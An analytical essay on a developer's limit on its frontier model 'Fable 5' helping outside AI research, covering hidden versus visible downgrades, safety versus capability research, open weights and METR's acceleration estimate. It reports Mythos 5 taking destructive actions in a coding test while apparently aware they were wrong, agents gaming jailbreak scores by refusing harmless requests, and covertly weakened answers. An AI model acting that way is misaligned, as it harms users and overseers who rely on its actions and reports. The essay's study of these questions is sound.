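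Mowshowitz says that every developer already trains its models to hold back on some subjects without telling users, but he thinks hidden limits do more damage by worrying people than by weakening answers. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests may make people suspicious about 3% of them. He would prefer visible downgrades even if they were ten times as common as hidden ones.

His first point is weaker as a defense of the original limit. A habit that a model acquires in training is the same for everyone who uses that version, so a second laboratory will see it too. But a detector that responds to the content of each request can treat two halves of the same experiment differently.

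### Power over the research agenda

The university experiment also shows how a company can unintentionally gain power over research. A cheaper way to train models on scattered computers would make universities less dependent on companies like Anthropic. Yet under the limit, the group working on this method gets a weaker tool than a historian translating old letters does. If the group abandons the method after a false negative result, Anthropic's engineers might still discover it with Mythos 5, and they would have no obligation to publish it.

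A visible fallback prevents the false result, but Anthropic still decides which kinds of research get its best model. Between June and October it changed the examples in its public description of the limit, and outsiders had no formal say. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* accepts that models this strong need safeguards, but says that who should decide is a harder question.

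A company that controls who may use its best model for AI research can extend its own lead. If Anthropic's best model speeds up AI research and only Anthropic can use it fully, Anthropic is more likely to build the next leading model, and more people will then need its permission. Howard warned about this growing imbalance when he proposed restricting only the leader.

The problem is more serious when there is less competition. A company that refuses to help with a project has little power over it if competitors sell equally good models without the restriction. It has far more power if its lead is large or if the others adopt the same rule. A waiting period raises less concern because the company places the burden on itself, although it still decides which models and projects the rule covers.

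### Is safety a cover for competition?

In Interconnects, Lambert accused Anthropic of mixing reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He reasoned that if Anthropic had considered frontier training as dangerous as hacking or biology, it would have delayed the model's release until it had a visible classifier for frontier training too. Anthropic added one within days, which weakens this piece of evidence.

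The timing also made people suspicious. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public and was valued at $965 billion. The Next Web reports that critics saw the policy as protectionist, because Anthropic had trained Claude on copyrighted text from the internet before it began to police what others took from Claude.

Anthropic has given three reasons for the limit: the danger of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, its terms of service, and national security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson added the third after the backlash. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimizing their chips.

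These reasons apply to different people, but the same classifier handles all of them. National security is a reason to turn away a Chinese chip designer but hardly a nonprofit in Seattle. The terms of service concern competitors, but the worry about weaker safeguards might also apply to an academic who competes with nobody.

Mowshowitz thinks it is legitimate for Anthropic to keep competitors from using its product to build rival models, and he accepts that its motives may be mixed. He criticizes the company for presenting the limit as purely a safety measure. His argument that the limit is legitimate is a good defense against the charge that Anthropic did something wrong by competing. But if the limit is partly an ordinary commercial restriction, a regulator has no reason to protect or copy it without separate evidence that it makes anyone safer.

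Critics often cite the fact that Anthropic kept full use of the model for itself. Tom Davidson of Forethought explained how that could follow from a concern for safety, in an argument that The AI Daily Brief summarizes:

- The greatest risks come from superintelligent AI, and managing them requires the leading company to be able to pause during an intelligence explosion.
- The company can afford to pause only if it has a decisive lead.
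- It can't keep such a lead if competitors use its best model for their own research.

Davidson nevertheless opposed the hidden version of the limit. The weak point in the argument is that a company with enough of a lead to pause could instead use it to move even further ahead. Anthropic's later pretraining delay is some evidence that it will give up part of its lead for safety, but the delay is short compared with the pause Davidson had in mind.

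Mowshowitz also notes that in June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for dangerously accelerating AI research, yet considered the model strong enough that rivals should be kept from using it for such research. Both judgments can be right, since they concern different risks. But a company might apply this double standard mainly to protect its market, or because it sincerely trusted its own safeguards more than anyone else's.

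Anthropic's use of its own model therefore can't settle the dispute about its motives. How it treats researchers who pose no commercial threat would be better evidence.

### Vetted access for researchers

Anthropic's simplest reply to the open-science objection is that the limit is narrow. Lambert agrees that few people are affected, but says they include people outside the large companies who help the public understand AI and put it to use. Losing a few dozen independent research groups could matter a great deal even if they account for almost none of Anthropic's traffic.

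A second reply is that other fields already restrict dangerous work. American laboratories, for example, must register with the government before they can keep the Ebola virus. In cybersecurity, Anthropic gives vetted partners access to Mythos 5 through a program called Glasswing, which had grown to roughly 200 organizations, according to *AI Waves 13*. Lambert accepts Anthropic's right to restrict the use of its models for hacking and biology, even where the classifiers frustrate users.

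The comparison supports vetting more than it supports the limit on Fable 5. A laboratory that meets the rules for handling Ebola can get permission from an agency that doesn't compete with it, whereas Anthropic competes with some of the people it turns away. But a training method is harder to contain than a virus in a freezer, because once a researcher publishes it, a careless developer can use it as easily as a careful one.

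In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert says Anthropic should have set up a program to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. He sees only one valid objection, which is that the company would need to know who its users were. No such program seems to exist yet for AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered researchers free API credits, but these only reduce the cost of ordinary access and don't remove the safeguards.

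Earlier attempts to protect independent research had limited success. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support, but the protections didn't become standard, and many of the same researchers were still asking for them a year later. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office also recommended against a related legal exemption, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from the law the exemption would have changed. Fable 5 would raise the same problem, because a legal right to test it would be of little use to researchers whose requests were answered by a weaker model.

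A program for AI researchers could approve specific projects and keep records of how each group used the model. It would have to prevent account sharing with unapproved users, which is difficult in universities, where students and visitors come and go. It would also have to decide whether approved groups could publish new training methods. Forbidding publication would defeat much of the purpose of academic research, but allowing it could help the developers Anthropic doesn't want to help.

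Vetted access would give approved researchers the tool they lost and let them check Anthropic's claims about the model. It wouldn't necessarily reduce the company's power, because a group that could lose its access might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. An independent panel that granted access and heard appeals would be better than a list kept by Anthropic.

### Open-weight models as a remedy

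Lambert would prefer researchers to depend less on developers' permission. Researchers who download an open-weight model have a copy that its developer can't withdraw or secretly weaken. The university group in the earlier example could state exactly which parameters it had used, and another laboratory could repeat the experiment with them. The developer might have trained hidden weaknesses into the model before publishing it, but everyone would have the same version and could look for them.

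Lambert also doesn't believe that one private company can permanently control such a powerful technology, and he expects governments to want it either under their own control or open to everyone. His example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic refused to give the department full access to Claude, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department then labeled the company a supply chain risk. Lambert thinks an open ecosystem would be much safer than a struggle over who controls a closed one.

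Access to a closed model can also depend on the government. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that after the release of Fable 5, the US administration for the first time ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, writes in *open platforms beat power plays* that such actions are pushing businesses and countries to look for AI that nobody else can turn off. He considers some of Fable's limits on hacking and bioweapons justified, but objects to the limit on building competing models. He points out that Anthropic itself benefited from open research, including the work of his former team at Google Brain.

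The main argument against open weights is that nobody can take back a published model, and past openness doesn't show that publishing every future model would be safe. If Anthropic published Fable 5's parameters, anyone with enough hardware could remove the safeguards and keep the hacking abilities. The careless developers Anthropic worries about would get the same help with their research as universities would. A later law could forbid those developers from using the model for this research, but inspectors would struggle to find every copy.

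Lambert's case is strongest for models somewhat behind the frontier, because publishing them adds less to what dangerous users can already do. Such models would be good enough for many experiments and would make the results easier to reproduce. But evaluators can't use them to learn what the newest closed models can do, and academics who use them would still have weaker tools than the staff of the leading companies. Open models that matched the best closed ones would remove that disadvantage, but they would also be the most dangerous to publish.

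In The Guardian's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes public investment instead of relying on companies to publish their best work. He calls for an AI "public option" and for funding open-source models whose origins and biases people can examine. He also wants open-source harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools and controls what it may do, designed to achieve useful goals without giving the model so much power. A public institution could also run a strong model on its own computers, which would keep the safeguards in place and give researchers access through a provider that doesn't compete with them. The institution's independence would matter, because a government that paid for the model could also decide which researchers could use it.

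## Whether capability research and safety research can be separated

A rule that restricts capability research but spares safety research can work only if people can tell the two apart. The coupling claim is that they can't, or not well enough. It combines four ideas, each of which would cause a different problem for a usage limit:

- Capability and safety researchers use the same code and skills, so a limit that takes help away from one group also takes it from the other.
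- Safety methods make models more capable, so an exemption for safety research would let much of the acceleration continue.
- Safety research needs the strongest models, both to study and as assistants, so a limit on those models holds it back.
- No classifier can tell the two kinds of research apart, so an automatic limit will block harmless work and miss some of the work it is meant to stop.

### The same code and skills

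Safety research and capability research overlap in code and skills. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of bad behavior such as deception and flattery. When the problem was power seeking, 95% of the methods the agents proposed used preference optimization, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely. AI companies use the same technique to make chatbots more helpful. The experiment was safety research because of its training data and scoring. If the agents had earned points for correct answers to mathematics problems, they would have used the same setup to look for ways to make models better at mathematics. The code is public, so anyone could try this.

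Scale is a better way to separate capability research from safety research. In the main experiment, each method used one chip for about half an hour of training. An engineer who spreads a training run over thousands of chips must handle network delays and hardware failures that never came up here. Restricting models from helping with large-scale infrastructure would therefore not affect most safety research of this kind.

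The overlap grows as safety researchers move to larger models. In two longer runs, Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents eight chips each for a week to improve models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Another experiment modified an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Safety researchers who train models of that size need much of the same infrastructure as capability researchers. Most of them work at companies where the limits on customers don't apply to staff.

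### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known safety method that also made AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score *r*. A common version assumes that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

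If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Depending on what people prefer, this can teach a model to write clearer code or to refuse to help build a bomb.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which critics blamed for starting a race between Google and Microsoft. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work, arguing that RLHF was not yet important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would increasingly have developed it anyway. He expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part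 of overall capability progress, since they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. But he did not think all RLHF work was good for safety.

One critic who commented on the post credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. Another commenter replied that this was 2% to 5% of the critic's own guess for total AI investment in 2023, which was $200 billion to $500 billion. The commenter estimated that such an increase might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would speed up general AI perhaps three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go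 directly toward that goal. That would raise the estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

These figures are guesses about ChatGPT, and RLHF research was responsible for only part of its effect. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and had used reinforcement learning for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano's defenders could point to comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better, though the two models may also have had different underlying data. Some commenters thought that ChatGPT impressed people mainly because it was free and easy to use. The critic replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which one outsider guessed had been trained without RLHF, was too unreliable to be a viable product.

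Participants in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also disagreed about whether RLHF would have arrived without safety researchers. One cited John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would probably have developed it or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had warned him about the commercial effects. Even if RLHF was inevitable, developing it sooner could still matter, both for the safety research it made possible and for the products.

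Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would at best have created an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that someone could later make all at once. A commenter replied that people could choose not to rush ahead then, either. The same disagreement applies to a waiting period, since postponed improvements may arrive together when the period ends.

RLHF shows that a safety method can make a product more useful, but not that most do, and estimates of how much it sped up AI range from days to a few months. A rule based on the purpose of research is also risky. In 2018, an exemption for safety research would have covered RLHF, and nobody could have known how much it would later help to sell chatbots. A rule against anything that makes models more useful would have stopped work on RLHF, but developers now use it to make models refuse dangerous requests.

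### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how closely safety and capability usually go together across dozens of models. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

To measure how capable each model was, they collected its scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of scores, with one row for each model, and *w* is the list of weights, the capability scores are

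*c* = *Bw*.

For chat models, this single score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the models came in the same order on both, 0% means no tendency either way, and −100% means the opposite order. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with the capability ranking. They treated anything below 40% as low.

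| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
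| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A higher score means greater safety on every test in the table. Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study correlated closely with capability. More capable models did better on these tests, but they were also more sycophantic and knew more about weapons.

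Even two measures of the same property could give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the actual outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. The second model appears better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on one language test had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

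Ren and colleagues compared different models and found that more capable ones often get better safety scores. This is only indirect evidence for the coupling claim, which requires that safety methods raise capability. A larger model may do better on TruthfulQA because it knows more facts, without any new safety research. Other safety scores had low or negative correlations with capability, which is evidence that some safety problems are separate, because building a more capable model does not solve them.

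The study is more damaging to rules that depend on how researchers describe their work. Ren and colleagues listed plausible arguments for and against treating various topics as safety research, and found that such arguments predicted the measured correlations poorly. A team trying to make a model more truthful might sincerely believe that its project qualified for a safety exemption, even if the project mostly made the model more knowledgeable. It would be better to ask for evidence that a project improves safety without a similar rise in general ability, but researchers usually don't have that evidence until the project is finished.

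Most of the models in the study are now far behind the frontier, but Anthropic's test results for Mythos 5 are similarly mixed. Anthropic called it the most capable model it had trained. Mythos 5 answered more factual questions correctly than Opus 4.8, but was more likely to contradict its stated beliefs under pressure and took destructive actions more often in a coding test. When a prompt referred to something that wasn't there, such as a missing attachment, Mythos 5 avoided making up the contents 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have trained the two models differently in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. But it is a recent case of a more capable model doing worse on several measures of safety.

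### Safety research with the second-best model

If safety researchers need the strongest available model as an assistant, even a perfectly targeted limit would be hard to impose without harming their work. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is relevant because its agents ran on Opus 4.8, the model that took over flagged requests when Anthropic released Fable 5.

The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods on an open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They shared their results on a forum, and a monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. The score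 for each test was

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before),

where 1 is a perfect result. A model that gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterward would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

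The agents made progress on all ten problems, but their best method closed 82% of the gap for deception and only about 26% for sycophancy. For every problem, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on larger models too, including one 4.7 times the size of the original.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, and the agents first surpassed the human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also benefited from luck, since their result was the best of about 150 scores that each contained some random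 error. In another 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

A safety researcher whose request was redirected from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 could therefore still do valuable work of this kind. The experiment shows that safety research can benefit greatly from AI without the best model. It can't show how much more a stronger model would have achieved, because it did not use Fable 5 to run the research.

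During a waiting period, a developer could presumably use an older model to make a new one safer, even without an exemption for safety work. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet by the Epoch Capabilities Index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. The best solution needed only about 2,400 training examples.

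This result is limited because Anthropic had already given the early version some safety training, and because the score covers only the study's ten kinds of behavior, as measured by an automated audit. Two of the three researchers were also at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, and the company has an interest in showing that its models can do safety research.

The work was also unusually easy to measure, but the scores could still be misleading. When a group of agents tried to improve the score on only one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two similar tests, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the result on the other worse than before training. Agents could also raise scores on jailbreak tests by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues needed several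 tests and a check for excessive refusals to avoid mistaking such gains for progress.

Much safety research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, considers how automated safety research could fail even if the AI isn't sabotaging it. People might accept a convincing argument that the next model is safe and miss a serious error in it. A stronger model might find errors that Opus missed, but it might also make mistakes that are harder for people to spot. Success on ten measurable problems therefore doesn't show that the second-best model, or even the best one, would be good enough for the hardest safety research.

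### The strongest models as subjects

The argument that researchers must study the strongest models is more convincing. Chen and colleagues warn that some problems may be new in frontier models, or too minor in weaker ones for anyone to have built a test for them. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. Researchers who can study only older models could miss all of these problems.

A limit on help with AI research blocks only part of safety research. Researchers can still test whether Fable 5 lies to customers by asking it questions about medicine, law or the weather. They can't properly measure how it behaves when asked to do a flagged task, such as building a training cluster. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about models sabotaging AI research, but it affects little other safety research.

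Researchers who want to study what happens inside Fable 5 need its parameters, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Anthropic's staff examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 while it took destructive actions, and concluded that the model was aware they were wrong. Outsiders could not have repeated that analysis on Fable 5 even without the limit on AI research.

A waiting period with an exemption for safety work handles this problem better, because a company's safety researchers can study the new model while its capability researchers wait.

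### How the rules would sort four requests

The Fable 5 limit depends on the kind of work, such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or chip design, while Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on the work's purpose and exempts safety and security work. The following table is inferred from the published wording of the two rules, not from a test of how Anthropic applies them.

| Request | Fable 5 limit | 14-day rule |
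|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous biology out of pretraining data | Likely to trigger, because it is part of a pretraining pipeline | Probably exempt as safety work |
| Find out how a small model represents true and false statements | Unlikely to trigger | Probably exempt as safety work |
| Speed up training across thousands of chips | Likely to trigger | Barred in most cases |
| Build a reward model | Unclear | Depends on what the model rewards |

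Both rules give the sensible answer for interpreting a small model and for speeding up distributed training, but even these cases have difficult versions. A team that learns how a small model works might use the discovery to design a better one, and a safety team might want faster training so that it can build a larger monitor.

The request to filter data is harder to classify. Removing instructions for making pathogens is safety research, but the code also has to read, sort and store a huge amount of text, like any other pretraining pipeline, so the Fable 5 classifier might flag it despite its purpose. Anthropic's own safety team could do the same work with a new model on the first day after approval. A capability researcher could also try to exploit the exemption by adding a filter for badly written text, which would make the next model more capable as well as safer.

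Building a reward model is the hardest work to classify as safety or capability research. The published examples of the Fable 5 limit don't mention post-training, but "frontier LLM development" could easily include it. Under the 14-day rule, a reward model that scores honesty should qualify for the exemption, and one that scores difficult programming should not. But a typical chatbot reward model might favor answers that are honest, helpful and correct at once. If staff divided the work into two projects, the projects would probably share most of their code, and an improvement in one would help the other.

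A classifier can identify the kind of work from the text of a request, but it often can't determine the purpose. A user can falsely claim to be a safety researcher, and a real one may paste in code without explanation. Inside a company, a reviewer can read the project plan, talk to the people involved and later check what they did with the result. The claim that capability and safety research can't be separated is therefore a stronger objection to automatic limits on outside users than to rules for a company's own staff, although staff have a greater incentive to interpret an exemption generously.

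### Mistakes on safety work

Anthropic acknowledges in the Fable 5 system card that, to release the model sooner, it prioritized its classifiers' coverage and left improving their precision for later. Users have reported that harmless work triggered the classifiers, but these anecdotes can't show how often this happens. One user asked Fable 5 to check and correct doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper, and the app switched to Opus 4.8. The user thought the answer was good and said they could tell the model had changed only from the notice. Another user asked about software for classifying bugs and triggered the separate hacking classifier, but got full help from Fable 5 after explaining the problem in a new conversation. Neither project was clearly safety research, but safety researchers also commonly check published results and look for bugs.

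Some researchers changed their plans without ever being flagged. While the limit was still hidden, one safety researcher discussed it with many friends in the field. Almost none could tell whether their projects would trigger it, which made them very reluctant to use Fable 5. Their work included interpretability and training models to be safer, which can resemble frontier development. The notices should have reduced this problem, because people can now try a request and see whether it triggers the limit.

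Anthropic also tested whether its models refuse to help with safety research, using single requests for coding help with a clear safety purpose (section 6.3.4 of the card). Mythos 5 refused least often. Fable 5 refused slightly more often, but still less than any previously tested model.

This is reassuring about the model's own willingness to help, but it is weak evidence about the classifier. The requests had a clear safety purpose, while many real ones are ambiguous. Each was also a single turn, whereas a long coding session contains much more text that could trigger the classifier. Anthropic lists no change to this test among the corrections it made when it replaced the hidden limit, so the results probably come from the earlier version, under which a deliberately weakened answer would not have counted as a refusal. A more useful test would run a large sample of real safety projects through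 the current classifier and count how many it flagged.

### Partial separation and the comparison of two slowdowns

Supporters of usage limits can accept much of the coupling claim and still argue that partial separation is enough. They can draw on differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in the early 2000s. He proposed trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, since the order in which they arrive can matter even if nobody can prevent either. Ren and colleagues use a related idea, differential safety progress, for technical improvements that raise a model's safety disproportionately compared with its other properties.

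Applied to a usage limit, this gives a simple condition. Let *c* be the fraction by which the limit slows capability research as a whole, and let *s* be the same for safety research. The amount of safety progress for each unit of capability progress then changes by a factor of

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *c*).

This is greater than 1 whenever *s* is smaller than *c*. If a limit slows capability research by 10% and safety research by 4%, about 7% more safety research will be done by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. If the numbers are reversed, about 6% less will be done.

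The slowdowns have to be measured across the whole field, not only among the people the limit affects. Suppose that Anthropic's customers do 10% of all frontier capability research but half of all safety research. If a limit slows their capability work by 20% and their safety work by only 5%, the classifier appears to target capability work well. But overall, capability research slows by 2% and safety research by 2.5%. The limit has slightly worsened the balance between the two, because most capability research takes place in companies that it doesn't restrict. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but outsiders very probably do a larger share of safety research than of frontier capability research.

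The same calculation favors a waiting period. If safety work is exempt, *s* should be close to zero, so even a small delay to capability research improves the balance. Dishonest or careless use of the exemption would also reduce *c*, and the rule would then achieve little, but it would do little harm to safety research. Christiano's argument about RLHF also supports the exemption. If safety researchers contribute only a small part of capability progress, exempting real safety work shouldn't undo much of the slowdown.

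An evenly applied limit might slow capability research more than safety research if current models help most with work that is easy to check. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because AI systems get quick feedback on many capability tasks, while some safety problems take days of observation to detect. But the ten problems in the experiment were also easy to check, and the agents were very helpful with them. A complete ban on AI assistance would mean giving up that work along with the research the ban was meant to stop.

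On balance, the evidence suggests that capability research can be partly separated from safety research in large-scale training infrastructure and chip design, which most safety projects don't need to improve. Separation looks harder for reward models and other training after pretraining, where the same method can make a model safer and more useful. A waiting period with a carefully reviewed exemption probably meets the condition. For the limit on Fable 5, the low refusal rates and the usefulness of Opus 4.8 suggest that *s* is small, but *c* may be even smaller.

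The condition concerns only the balance between capability research and safety research. Someone who supports usage limits mainly to give public institutions more time could accept a limit that slowed both equally, or even one that prevented some safety research, as long as it gained enough time to be worth it.

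## How much frontier models speed up AI research

A limit on a frontier model can delay AI research by no more than the time the model would have saved. Withholding a model that makes research 5% faster changes little, but withholding one that makes it twice as fast could gain a lot of time. A doubling would also mean that the acceleration that worries supporters of limits has already begun. Published estimates of the speed-up range from slightly below 1x (a slowdown) to about 12x, in large part because they measure different things.

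### Code, tasks and progress

Code output is the amount of code a team produces. Task speed is how quickly people finish a given job with AI compared with working without it. The rate of AI progress is how fast the resulting models improve. This last measure is the one that matters for the time argument, and it may rise only a little even when code output rises a lot.

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. A new model makes her coding three times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the overall speed-up is

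1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 3, this is 1 / (0.5 + 0.167) = 1.5. Even if coding took no time, she would only be twice as fast, because the other half of her work would take as long as before.

She could also keep coding for half the week and write three times as much. But if each project still needs the same reading and planning, she would finish no more projects. Finishing 1.5 times as many projects wouldn't necessarily make AI progress 1.5 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. Suppose labor and computing power matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If the number of chips stayed fixed, progress would be √1.5, or about 1.22, times as fast.

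| Measure | Gain from coding three times as fast |
|---|---|
| Code written, if she codes for as many hours as before | 3 |
| Projects finished, if each needs both kinds of work | 1.5 |
| AI progress, if labor and a fixed stock of chips matter equally | 1.22 |

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers have become, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One reader of his post noted that code output can't more than double if half the work was originally something other than coding and each piece of code still takes as much of that other work as before. A larger increase would mean that one of these assumptions is wrong, perhaps because people are writing code that needs less thought or because AI is speeding up the other work too. Another reader reported being able to test more product ideas than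 before but finding good ones about as often.

Task speed can also mislead. METR (2026) points out that people with an AI assistant take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, even if those tasks weren't worth doing before. AI can also make more valuable work possible, which speed measures would miss. METR thinks speed probably overstates the gain in value, so it asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. METR's *Featured Research* gives the median self-reported change as between 1.4 and 2 times, and warns that there are reasons to doubt a number that large.

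### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about the rate of progress inside an AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. They also read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld data in a few cases because it considered the data too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

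METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes.

The main measurement behind this judgment uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

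The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR based its estimate on data that included three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models.

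Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after the first Mythos model appeared, cites outside estimates that put the model on the existing trend. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

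The result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement and therefore the apparent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

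Going from 150 to 160 on the index may also take more or less research than going from 140 to 150, so the score can grow twice as fast without progress doubling by any other measure. METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index favors tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates rose again recently, and the index has at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

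### Why progress sped up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. AI companies have bought enormous numbers of chips, and larger training runs produce better models. But computing power was already growing before October 2025, and growth at the same rate would explain continued progress but not the increase in its speed.

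That finding doesn't rule out every other explanation. Anthropic could have used more chips for small experiments, hired better researchers or found an unusually good training method. A new method has sped up AI progress before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Todd, Epoch dates the faster trend on its own index to early 2024. That trend therefore covers most of METR's baseline period and can't easily explain a second acceleration in late 2025, but it shows that progress can speed up without AI doing the research.

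METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It considers this number very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps people do research rather than doing it on its own, though there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. METR considers its interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

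Before the study, a large acceleration would have surprised METR. Good ideas become harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so some other input would have had to grow a lot to compensate. AI labor could plausibly be that input, because a company can add a lot of it quickly. This also weakens Dean Ball's point that companies were spending far more computing power on running their models, because if those models were doing research, running them is one of the ways AI could have caused the acceleration.

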